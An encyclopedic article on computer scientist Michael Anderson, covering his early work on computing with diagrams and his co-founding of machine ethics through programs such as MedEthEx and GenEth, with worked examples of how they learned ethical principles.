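# Michael Anderson, computer scientist and co-founder of machine ethics

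## His career and his early work on computing with diagrams

Michael Anderson is a computer scientist, professor emeritus at the University of Hartford in Connecticut, and one of the founders of machine ethics, the attempt to make machines act on ethical principles of their own. He works with his wife, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, professor emerita at the University of Connecticut. In the podcast interview *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson*, Byford (2017) credited the couple with helping to turn the subject into a field of study. Their best-known work includes a 2010 article in *Scientific American*, which presented the first robot guided by an ethical principle, and the book *Machine Ethics* (2011). Before his work on machine ethics, Anderson spent most of a decade studying how a computer can reason with pictures.

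He is easy to confuse with Michael L. Anderson, a philosopher of cognitive science. Both published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2003, on different subjects.

Machine ethics, one of four ideas that come up throughout his later work, is research on making the behaviour of machines themselves ethically acceptable, as distinct from the ethics of the people who use them. It covers what a robot ought to do when a patient refuses a pill, for example, but not whether a nurse may leave the patient alone with the robot, which is a question about the nurse.

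The philosopher James Moor coined the term "explicit ethical agent" for a machine that represents ethical principles and reasons with them. A lawnmower that stops its blade when someone lifts it is not one, because its designers built in the safety feature without giving it ethical principles to reason with.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross used the term "prima facie duty" for a duty that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a duty to turn up, but may be right to stay with an injured stranger instead. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty is stronger, which makes his theory difficult to turn into a program.

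The Andersons got around this by using inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that finds logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For example, given a family tree and some pairs of people who are, or are not, grandparent and grandchild, the method can find the rule that a grandparent is a parent of a parent. The Andersons' systems use ethical dilemmas as the examples.

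### Posts and dates

Anderson earned his doctorate in computer science and engineering at the University of Connecticut, according to Byford. The only full set of dates for the rest of his career comes from a weak source, Coursalytics' *Michael Anderson*, an unsigned profile on an executive-education site. The profile, which cites no sources, lists him as a lecturer at Connecticut from 1990 to 1994 and a visiting assistant professor at Sacred Heart University from 1994 to 1995. It then places him at Hartford from 1995 to 2017, with a period as associate professor at Fordham University in New York in 2001 and 2002.

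Conference and publishing records support parts of the profile, especially his time at Fordham. Haarslev's *Call for Papers* (2001) still listed Anderson at Hartford on 30 July 2001. The softcover of Anderson, Meyer and Olivier's *Diagrammatic Representation and Reasoning* (2001) came out on 5 October, and its publisher, Springer, gives his affiliation as Fordham. So does the committee list printed with Hegarty, Meyer and Narayanan's *Preface* (2002) to a conference volume, dated March 2002. He therefore probably moved at the start of the 2001 academic year, which matches the profile. His 2003 journal article also lists Fordham, but because journals are slow to publish, this may only reflect where he was when he submitted it.

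The date he started at Hartford is less certain. Only the profile gives 1995, though he was certainly there by 2000, when he helped to run a conference from the university. One reference list dates his dissertation to 1997. If both years are right, he taught at Hartford for two years before finishing his doctorate, which is perfectly possible. He had retired by October 2017, when Byford introduced him as emeritus. None of these dates comes from a university record, so they are best treated as approximate.

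He seems to have kept working after he retired. The couple's project site, Machine Ethics, still has him at Hartford and lists three projects that began in 2018, 2020 and 2022, without end dates.

### Why a machine should handle diagrams

Systems built from sentences, such as first-order logic, have dominated modern logic, and logicians have largely seen diagrams as a marginal aid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning*. Anderson wanted diagrams to have a standing of their own in artificial intelligence. In *Towards Diagram Processing* (2002), he argued that we will expect intelligent agents to be fluent with diagrams, just as we will require them to cope with natural language. He made the same case in a research grant summary, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, writing that the real world is "rife with diagrammatic information"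 and that an agent able to reason with it directly could act with more autonomy.

Anderson also had a methodological reason for working with diagrams. In their 2003 article, *Diagram Processing: Computing with Diagrams*, he and Robert McCartney, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, conceded that many problems need other representations besides diagrams. They still used diagrams as far as they could, arguing that nobody can judge what each kind of representation is good for until researchers understand all of them equally well (quoted in Davies's 2006 summary of the article). This explains why they used diagrams to solve puzzles that ordinary programs already solved well.

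Anderson and McCartney defined a diagram as a two-dimensional abstraction that resembles what it stands for, so a map is a diagram but a photograph is not. They drew on the philosopher Aaron Sloman's distinction between representations that resemble what they stand for and those that do not. An outline map of the United States, for example, has the country's shape, while the letters "USA" look nothing like it.

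A diagram holds information in the positions of the things it shows. If two maps cover the same ground at the same scale, each place appears at the same position on both, so a program can compare them to find that Kansas contains prairie, even if nobody has recorded that as a separate fact. The computer stores the maps as numbers, so a sceptic can fairly say that this "reasoning with diagrams" is done by arithmetic.

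### How inter-diagrammatic reasoning works

Anderson and McCartney called their method inter-diagrammatic reasoning because it draws inferences by combining whole diagrams with one another. They first published on it in 1995.

The program starts by laying a grid of tiles, called tesserae after the pieces of a mosaic, over the diagram. Each tile gets a number for how dark it is or, if the diagram is in colour, one number for each of the printing inks cyan, magenta and yellow. The program then treats the map or chessboard as a grid of values and has no list of the objects in the picture.

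The program then combines diagrams tile by tile with a small set of operators, including AND, NOT and overlay. These must be like diagrams, meaning that they have the same tiling, so each tile in one corresponds to a tile in the other. The result is another diagram of the same kind, which can be used directly in the next operation, and it makes visible something that was only implicit in the originals.

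In the simplest arithmetic that fits the names, AND keeps the lower of the two values, so a tile stays dark only if it was dark in both diagrams; NOT swaps dark and light; and overlay adds the values, so a tile shaded in both diagrams becomes darker.

The game of Battleship, in which a player fires at squares to find hidden ships, was one of the authors' own test cases, and Davies notes that they used overlay there to help decide the next move. A made-up example shows why that would work. Take a single row of six tiles with a ship three tiles long somewhere in it. The ship can lie in four places, and each of them makes a diagram:

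| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 | Tile 4 | Tile 5 | Tile 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlay of all four | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two middle tiles are darkest because three of the four possible ships cross them, so the player should fire at one of those. Suppose the shot at tile 3 misses. The program discards every diagram that is dark at tile 3, which leaves only the fourth place, so one miss is enough to locate the ship. The advice to aim for the middle comes from overlaying the diagrams, without anyone having to program it in, and it would change automatically if the board had a different shape.

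The other test case is the n-queens problem, a chess puzzle in which the solver must place n queens on an n-by-n board so that no queen attacks another. In *Diagrammatic Reasoning and Cases*, Anderson and McCartney (1996) set a harder version, where the solver starts from a faulty arrangement and must reach a correct one by moving as few queens as possible. Their working system combined diagrams with case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a stored solution to an old one and adapting it.

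A board of four rows and four columns is small enough to do by hand. This example, too, is an illustration and not theirs, and their program may have gone about it differently. A 1 marks a queen and a 0 an empty square. The four-queens problem has exactly two solutions, here A and B, and the program compares the faulty board with each by means of AND:

| Row | Faulty board | Solution A | Board AND A | Solution B | Board AND B |
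|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |

The faulty board has two queens side by side in row 4, and one of them also shares a diagonal with the queen in row 2. Combining it with A leaves two dark tiles, which mark the queens already in the right place, so the other two of the four must move. Combining it with B leaves only one dark tile, so three would have to move. A is therefore the better choice. The same operators then give the moves. The faulty board AND (NOT A) leaves dark the queens to be moved, in row 1, column 4 and row 4, column 3. A AND (NOT the faulty board) leaves dark the empty squares where they belong, in row 1, column 3 and row 3, column 4.

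Smith's *Solving UVa 11085 with Recursive Backtracking* treats almost the same puzzle as a programming exercise, on a full chessboard with one queen in each column. It uses the conventional technique of placing queens one at a time and backing up whenever the arrangement fails. Eight moves are always enough, since each queen can reach any square in its own column in one move.

By comparison, the pictorial method is very direct, but it depends on its store of solutions. The best match is only the best of the solutions stored, so it is guaranteed to be the best answer only if the store is complete. The puzzle has 92 solutions for eight queens, which are easy to store, but more than fourteen million for sixteen. It is a good demonstration that a whole computation can be done with diagrams, but a poor reason to give up ordinary search.

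### Questions to a map

Anderson and McCartney proposed what they called a diagrammatic information system, which lets a user ask questions about a set of diagrams and get a new diagram as the answer. The example in Davies starts with two maps of the United States, one showing grassland and the other showing the states. If a user asks which states have grassland, the system should produce a third map with those states in a different colour.

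The operators can do this in a few steps. First, AND combines the diagram of one state with the grassland map. The state is kept if any tile in the result is dark and dropped if every tile is blank, which means it has no grassland. After the same step is repeated for the other states, overlaying the ones that remain produces a diagram of the answer.

This method takes a lot of computation to answer one question. On a map of a thousand tiles by a thousand, checking fifty states takes fifty million tile comparisons, while a ready-made table of states and their vegetation would need only fifty lookups. But someone has to make that table, and a table made for grassland can't answer questions about rainfall or railway lines. The same few steps work on any two maps that share a grid, which is an advantage for an agent that has to answer unpredictable questions.

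Many questions need facts that maps don't show. For example, finding the states that have grassland and more than five million inhabitants requires a census table as well as a map. The system had to reason over both kinds of data, so the authors extended SQL, the standard language for querying databases, into a version for diagrams that they named DSQL. Anderson kept working on the problem, and RankDBLP, an index of conference papers, lists a 2002 paper by him and Brian Andersen on querying mixed data in such a system.

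The National Science Foundation supported the work under grant IIS-9820368. According to the abstract in Grantome, Anderson and his students planned to pull the earlier results together, examine how the theory relates to image processing, and build a diagram information system to test it. He reported that the approach had already produced diagrammatic solutions in spatial configuration, inductive learning, scheduling and DNA sequencing, among other areas. This is good evidence that the approach can be applied to varied problems, but the abstract doesn't compare the diagrams with the usual methods in any of those areas, so it gives no evidence that they did better.

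### The diagrams conference and the 2002 volume

Anderson also did a fair amount of organising in this small field. He edited the papers of a 1997 symposium on reasoning with diagrams, a collection that *Mathematical Reasoning with Diagrams* cites. He was also a program chair of Diagrams 2000, held in Edinburgh from 1 to 3 September, alongside Peter Cheng of Nottingham and Volker Haarslev of Hamburg. McCartney sat on the program committee, and the conference's *Call for Papers* directed authors to a website hosted on a Hartford server.

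The meeting was the first of a series. Until then, researchers on diagrams had met in at least four separate workshop series, including Thinking with Diagrams and Theory of Visual Languages. Cheng, Anderson and Haarslev explained in their *Preface* (2000) that the organisers merged these because diagrams concern psychology as much as computing, and neither discipline could study them properly alone. The call drew more than 120 papers and posters, according to the FOM mailing list's *conference on diagrams*, and the committee accepted 31 papers and 10 posters. Submissions came from philosophers, engineers, speech pathologists and textile technologists. The diagrams discussed ranged from bar charts to Celtic knots.

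The volume *Diagrammatic Representation and Reasoning* followed a year later, with a copyright date of 2002. Anderson edited it with Bernd Meyer of Monash University and Patrick Olivier of the University of York. It divides its subject into cognitive and formal aspects and has 32 chapters, including Anderson's account of his diagrammatic information system. Sloman wrote on whether there are diagrams in the mind, and another chapter deals with tactile maps. Anderson and colleagues asked whether there was yet a science of diagrams.

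Anderson's 2003 article with McCartney collected results they had previously published piecemeal, and it is the fullest statement of the method. Within a year, Anderson had a very different kind of program to present, an ethical adviser called Jeremy.

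## Founding machine ethics and building the first ethical advisers

Anderson built Jeremy with Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, another computer scientist. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the couple, traces the idea to the turn of the century, a few years before the program. Michael Anderson recalled that most people then still thought of ethical machines as science fiction. He wanted to show that machines raise ethical concerns long before they are fully autonomous, that a computer can represent ethics and calculate with it, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does.

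Susan Leigh Anderson wanted to find the missing rule for settling conflicts between Ross's duties. In their 2009 paper *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons wrote that the chance of finding such a rule with a computer's help was a major reason she took up machine ethics. She was the team's ethicist, and her background in biomedical ethics later helped decide what the programs were about.

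Anderson and Armen were the computer scientists, and because the three published together, it is hard to say who did what. Armen was a visiting assistant professor at Amherst College in 2006. He co-wrote the team's papers from 2004 to 2006, but the 2007 article and the 2011 book carry only the couple's names.

### From a workshop paper to a field

The first paper, "Towards Machine Ethics", appeared at a 2004 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in San Jose. The workshop's main topic was how to organise groups of software agents.

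That November, the National Science Foundation approved a small exploratory grant. NSF's *SGER* (2005) lists $110,631 for two years from January 2005, with the Andersons and Armen as investigators. The team promised two prototypes, a website, a position paper answering objections to machine ethics, and a symposium.

The symposium took place in autumn 2005, and AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers. Their subjects include a mobile robot guided by utilitarian principles, Asimov's laws of robotics, the legal status of machines, and deontic logic, which is the logic of obligation and permission. One paper offers "a critical view" of machine ethics.

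In 2006 the couple edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* that included Moor's paper on explicit ethical agents. The next year, they argued in an invited *AI Magazine* article that machines should be agents of this kind because a machine with principles can justify what it does. In 2011 they still introduced the subject in *Machine Ethics* as "a new field of research".

The symposium and the special issue probably did more to establish the field than the first paper, because they gave people already working on the problem a place to publish together. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey, still cites the 2007 article for the idea that this research may contribute to ethics itself.

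### Whether the Andersons were first

The term "machine ethics" predates their work. In 1987, the science writer Mitchell Waldrop called in *AI Magazine* for a theory and practice of machine ethics, arguing that intelligent machines would have values built into them whether or not their programmers intended it.

Others had also taken up the problem before them. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen, with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, published a paper on artificial moral agents and how to test them. Bruce McLaren had also built programs for ethical reasoning before Jeremy. In 2003 he described one of them, SIROCCO, which finds past cases and principles relevant to a new dilemma in engineering ethics but leaves the decision to the user.

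Allen later wrote a book, *Moral Machines*, with the ethicist Wendell Wallach. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen described their question as the practical one of how to morally improve the machines that people were already building. He and Wallach had presented their ideas with Iva Smit at the Andersons' symposium.

In Anderson and colleagues, the interviewers called the couple the "originators" of machine ethics, which is too strong given this history. The notes to Byford's podcast use a more careful phrase, "almost coining Machine Ethics". "Co-founder" seems fair to both Anderson and the other pioneers if it means someone who gave a scattered subject a name, a meeting and a research programme.

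### Jeremy and the arithmetic of pleasure

The team began with the ethical theory that looked easiest to program. Hedonistic act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure, after subtracting displeasure, with everyone affected counting equally. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the program its name, described this as "moral arithmetic". The full formula for each possible action is:

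Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The total includes every person the action affects. Intensity is positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure, and the action with the highest total is chosen.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a simpler working program, Jeremy, which left out duration. For each person and each action, the user chose one of five levels of pleasure, scored from 2 to −2, and one of three levels of likelihood, scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplied the two scores and added up the results.

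The authors thought a machine might follow this theory better than people do. It doesn't make slips in arithmetic, it has no friends to favour, and it can consider every option. They gave up on utilitarianism because of what it recommends even when the arithmetic is right. Their example was killing one person to save five. Suppose a user enters death as "very displeasurable" and survival as "very pleasurable", all of it very likely:

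| Action | The five | The one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the one | 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8 | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | 6.4 |
| Do nothing | 5 × −2 × 0.8 = −8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −6.4 |

Jeremy would recommend the killing by a wide margin. Its short scale is another weakness, because a user might well give a bad toothache −2, the lowest possible score.

The team wanted a theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They judged that utilitarianism could meet the first three requirements but failed the fourth, because it allows one person's rights to be violated whenever this increases the total good. Anderson and Anderson later added, in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), that it ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour.

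### W.D. and the problem of weights

The second program, W.D., took its name from Ross. His list has seven duties: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making up for wrongs), gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not causing harm) and self-improvement. The team liked the list because it considers consequences without treating them as all that matters. Ross also treated harming someone as worse than failing to help, which fits the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

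In W.D., the user scored how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and the program chose the action with the highest weighted sum, according to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). The couple's 2009 article has a dilemma that shows how this works. Someone has promised to clean their parents' gutters, but a friend to whom they owe a favour calls to say that her car has broken down. With some invented scores, the sums are:

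| Action | Fidelity | Gratitude | Beneficence | Total with equal weights | Total with fidelity doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the gutters | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fetch the friend | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The friend wins if the duties weigh the same, and the parents win if promises count double. Everything therefore depends on the weights.

Another survey, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), reports that W.D. used inductive logic programming instead, but it probably confuses W.D. with the team's next program. NSF funded a plan for a prototype that "learns weights of competing duties", which matches the weighted sum. By 2006 the team was presenting inductive logic programming as its answer to the shortcomings of weights.

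### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

The next program, MedEthEx, was also an adviser. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Susan Leigh Anderson (2005) argued for starting with advisers because this avoids having to settle the ethical status of the machine itself. Advisers also had practical advantages, since a human user can supply the facts and take over when even the experts disagree.

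The team chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other areas. Medicine also had a shorter list of duties, from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: beneficence, nonmaleficence, justice and respect for the patient's autonomy. MedEthEx used all of these except justice. It dealt with a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

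Much depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. A fully autonomous refusal requires that the patient understand the situation well enough and be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores +2 for nonmaleficence, +2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 for the same duties. The ethicists judge that accepting it is right because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.

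The program works with duty differentials, meaning how much more one action satisfies a duty than the other does. For accepting the refusal of the antibiotic, they are −4, −4 and +3. These are the differentials in all four training cases, always in favour of the correct action:

| Training case | Correct action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic refused on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
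| Relief for a virus refused because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy refused by a patient in denial about cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Facial surgery refused out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Two of these cases are enough to show why a weighted sum fails. Suppose the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are n, b and a. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b to be greater than 2a, so n + b must be greater than a. The antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b, so n + b must be less than three quarters of a. No positive value of a satisfies both. Anderson and colleagues said only that linear weights were not expressive enough, but their training cases prove it, at least on this scale. If a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, suitable weights would exist.

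### The rule it learned

The team gave MedEthEx the four cases as positive examples and made four negative ones by swapping the actions. Inductive logic programming then produced a principle, which is a rule for saying which of two actions is ethically preferable. It has four clauses, and an action is preferable if it meets any one of them:

- Autonomy favours it by at least 3.
- Nonmaleficence counts against it by no more than 1, beneficence by no more than 3 and autonomy by no more than 1.
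- Nonmaleficence favours it by at least 1, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.
- Beneficence favours it by at least 3, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.

Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic meets the first clause. Trying again meets none of them, because autonomy counts against it by 3.

The principle is that a health worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if there is any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The authors believed that nobody had stated it before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought.

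There were only 18 possible cases. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, the harm from going without treatment is nil, some or severe, and the lost benefit also has three levels, so the total is 2 × 3 × 3. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the advice is to accept it in all nine cases. The other nine come out like this:

| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
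|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The authors report that the rule gave the right answer in the 14 cases outside the training set. This is a success for the method, since four examples produced a short rule that a doctor can read and dispute. But the test is very small. An ethicist could judge all 18 cases in an afternoon, and the four training cases happen to come from four different parts of the table.

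The domain is also easier than it looks, because avoiding harm and providing benefit never conflict. Each is either a reason to try again or not at stake. A risky operation that could greatly improve a patient's life or do severe harm would have differentials of −4 for nonmaleficence, +4 for beneficence and 0 for autonomy. Operating meets the fourth clause, but not operating meets the third, so under the rule each action is preferable to the other. The team did expect to revise the clauses as new cases came in, an approach they took from the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which involves going back and forth between principles and judgements about cases until the two agree.

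### How much the scoring decides

A sceptic could say that the ethicist makes most of the ethical judgments before the program starts. In the antibiotic case, a person has to answer the hard question of whether the patient's refusal is autonomous. The patient's religious belief counts as part of an autonomous decision, so accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy. If a user saw the belief as an irrational fear, accepting would score +1, and the program would advise trying again to change the patient's mind.

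The authors' reply was partly practical. MedEthEx asks users questions about the case and uses knowledge from ethicists to turn the answers into scores, so users don't have to invent them. Health workers will usually know the relevant facts. A person deciding without the program would need the same information but would have no rule for balancing the duties.

Anderson and Anderson argued that when ethicists disagree about a dilemma, putting it into this form may help to resolve it, or will at least show exactly what they disagree about. They added that machines probably shouldn't act where there is no consensus. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they still defended learning from cases where applied ethicists find the right action clear.

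I find the reply convincing as a defence of the rule, but it doesn't address the scoring. The questions help users score cases consistently, but they also build in the ethicists' view of what counts as autonomous. The correct answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, whose views the authors took to reflect a consensus. Agreement with those answers shows that the program captured these ethicists' judgements, which others in the field might not share.

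MedEthEx remained a prototype. By 2009 the Andersons wanted a program to work out the duties and the scale in dialogue with ethicists, instead of fixing them in advance. The program, which became GenEth, would start from the assumption that there is at least one duty.

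## GenEth and the robots guided by its principles

MedEthEx only gave advice, and a person decided what to do with it. The Andersons then let a machine act on its principle. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008), presented at an AAAI symposium in Arlington, Virginia, described a prototype for the care of elderly people. EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare", used a learned principle to guide its own actions. Two years later, the Andersons applied the idea to a walking robot.

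### The robot that reminded patients about medicine

The robot was Nao, a humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010), an article in *Scientific American*, reported that Nao could find a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email an overseer, usually a doctor. Its ethical task was to decide when to remind a patient about a medicine and when to tell the overseer that the patient hadn't taken it.

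Like MedEthEx, Nao had to balance the duties of doing good, preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Reminding a patient too often or contacting the doctor too soon violates that autonomy.

The overseer entered the time the medicine was due, the greatest harm that could come from missing it, and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with the greatest benefit that could be lost and how many hours that loss would take. Nao used these figures to calculate how its duty scores changed over time. Suppose a painkiller is due at noon, and missing it does considerable harm, scored as 2, after four hours. If the harm builds up evenly, it reaches 1 at two o'clock. Nao reminded the patient once the scores made reminding preferable to waiting, and emailed the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit.

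Nao followed MedEthEx's rule without the condition about autonomous refusals, so it was supposed to challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to do good. Nao's inputs don't include the patient's reason for refusing, and the Andersons assumed the patient was a competent adult. As worded, the rule would make Nao challenge a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, a decision MedEthEx would accept. This matters less than it would for a doctor pressing someone to have surgery, because a reminder is a mild challenge.

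The same article describes an imaginary version of EthEl spending a day in a care home, where it charges its batteries, fetches a nurse for a resident in distress and reminds another to take his medicine. By 2010 the Andersons were using the name for a more capable robot they hoped to see, while the real one chose among only a few options.

### Whether it was the first

The magazine's photo caption called Nao "the first robot to have been programmed with an ethical principle", a claim the Andersons qualified in the text with "to our knowledge".

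Later evidence mostly supports them. In *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only two efforts to equip robots with moral principles, the Andersons' and their own earlier work. The survey *Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) counted five demonstrations of ethical robots, and all but the Andersons' date from 2014 or later. It also mentions the roboticist Ronald Arkin's 2009 proposal for an "ethical governor" to stop a robot from acting unethically, but notes that Arkin hadn't tested it on real robots.

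This evidence has weaknesses. Alan Winfield co-wrote both papers, so they aren't really independent, although he had built a rival robot and had no obvious reason to favor the Andersons. The survey also cites the Andersons' 2014 paper on GenEth, not the 2010 robot, and doesn't count a paper from their 2005 symposium on a mobile robot guided by utilitarian principles.

The claim is probably true if it means the first physical robot to choose its actions by consulting an explicit ethical principle, but false if it means the first robot designed with ethical considerations, since any machine with a safety cut-out has those. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, more cautiously called the couple's work "pioneering".

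### How GenEth represents a dilemma

Nao's three duties came from medical ethics. A robot with more tasks, or a car, would need other duties, which nobody had listed. GenEth, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer", helps an ethicist draw up the list and learns the principle at the same time. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) introduced the system at an AAAI conference, and a fuller version of the paper appeared in the robotics journal *Paladyn* in 2018. The Andersons wrote the program in Common Lisp and made a Mac version free to download.

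GenEth starts from the ethically relevant features of an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number represents the degree to which an action has a feature (positive) or lacks it (negative). Each feature comes with a duty to either maximise or minimise it. If the duty is to minimise harm, an action with a harm value of 2 scores −2 on that duty.

For GenEth, an action is nothing more than its list of duty scores, which mathematicians call a tuple. As in MedEthEx, a case consists of the duty differentials between the better action and the worse one, and swapping the two gives the matching negative case. A principle is again a set of alternative clauses, but each now has a lower bound for every differential:

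p(a₁, a₂) is true if
(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here p(a₁, a₂) means that action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂. Δd₁ is the differential for the first duty, n is the number of duties and m is the number of clauses. To be preferable, a₁ has to reach every bound in at least one clause. A negative bound limits how much worse than a₂ it may do on that duty.

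### Two driving cases worked through

The example in the 2014 paper is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should leave the driver alone. In the second, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing in the way, so the car should take over. Three duties are enough for both:

| | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver autonomy |
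|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Case 1: leave the driver alone (correct) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 1 differentials** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2: take control (correct) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver alone | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 2 differentials** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

Scores lie between −1 and 1, so a differential can't go below −2. GenEth therefore begins with the clause (−2, −2, −2), which every possible case satisfies. It then raises the bounds until the clause no longer covers any negative case. After the first case, it only has to raise the bound for autonomy, and the principle becomes (−2, −2, −1).

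The second case breaks this rule. Its positive version, (0, 2, −2), fails the bound for autonomy, while its negative version, (0, −2, 2), passes every bound. GenEth starts again from the most general clause and raises the bounds until both negative cases drop out. That also loses one of the positive cases, so it adds a second clause to cover it. The result is ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)), and it sorts all four cases correctly:

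| Case | Differentials | First clause (−2, −1, −1) | Second clause (−2, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, positive | (0, 0, 2) | Met | Fails on lane |
| Case 1, negative | (0, 0, −2) | Fails on autonomy | Fails on lane |
| Case 2, positive | (0, 2, −2) | Fails on autonomy | Met |
| Case 2, negative | (0, −2, 2) | Fails on lane | Fails on lane |

An action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 worse on both staying in lane and autonomy. Preventing collisions is not yet a factor, because it made no difference in either case.

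### When two cases contradict each other

GenEth can't give opposite verdicts on two cases with the same numbers. If the ethicist is right to give them opposite verdicts, the cases must differ in a way the numbers don't reflect, and the ethicist has to add a feature or widen a scale.

When two cases get identical scores but call for different actions, the system needs either a new feature or a finer scale, and speeding can illustrate both. Suppose the only duties are to respect the driver's autonomy and to keep within the speed limit. A reckless driver and a driver rushing a passenger to hospital get identical scores, but the car should stop only the reckless one. Distinguishing them requires a new feature, the prevention of imminent harm to people, which GenEth's third case introduces. Now suppose the ethicist would stop a driver who is far over the limit but not one who is slightly over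 it. These drivers differ only in degree, so the scale for speeding has to run to 2 instead of 1.

With six cases and five duties, GenEth produced a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

- It does better by at least 1 on staying in lane.
- It does better by at least 1 on preventing collisions.
- It does better by at least 1 on preventing imminent harm.
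- It does better by at least 1 on keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 worse on preventing imminent harm.
- It does no more than 1 worse on lane, autonomy, speed and imminent harm.

The first clause is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could steer back. Steering back scores 1 for the lane and −2 for imminent harm, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 2. Steering back meets the first clause because it does better on the lane by 2, and leaving the driver alone meets the third because it does better on harm by 4. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, so hitting the child is no worse than missing it under the principle.

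The Andersons acknowledged that so few cases couldn't cover everything and that more would refine the principle. An ethicist can easily fix this instance by entering the child as a seventh case, which forces GenEth to tighten the first clause. But someone has to think of that case first. The software's help system suggests what type of case to try next, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

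GenEth also leaves out time and probability. Anderson and Anderson called these "meta-features", which affect the scores but don't belong in the principle, and left them to other parts of the robot.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by comparing the system's answers with those of five ethicists. Their Ethical Turing Test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: medication reminders, treatment refusals of the kind MedEthEx handled, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists chose the same action as the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%.

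One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions, which comes to 95 out of 112, or 85%.

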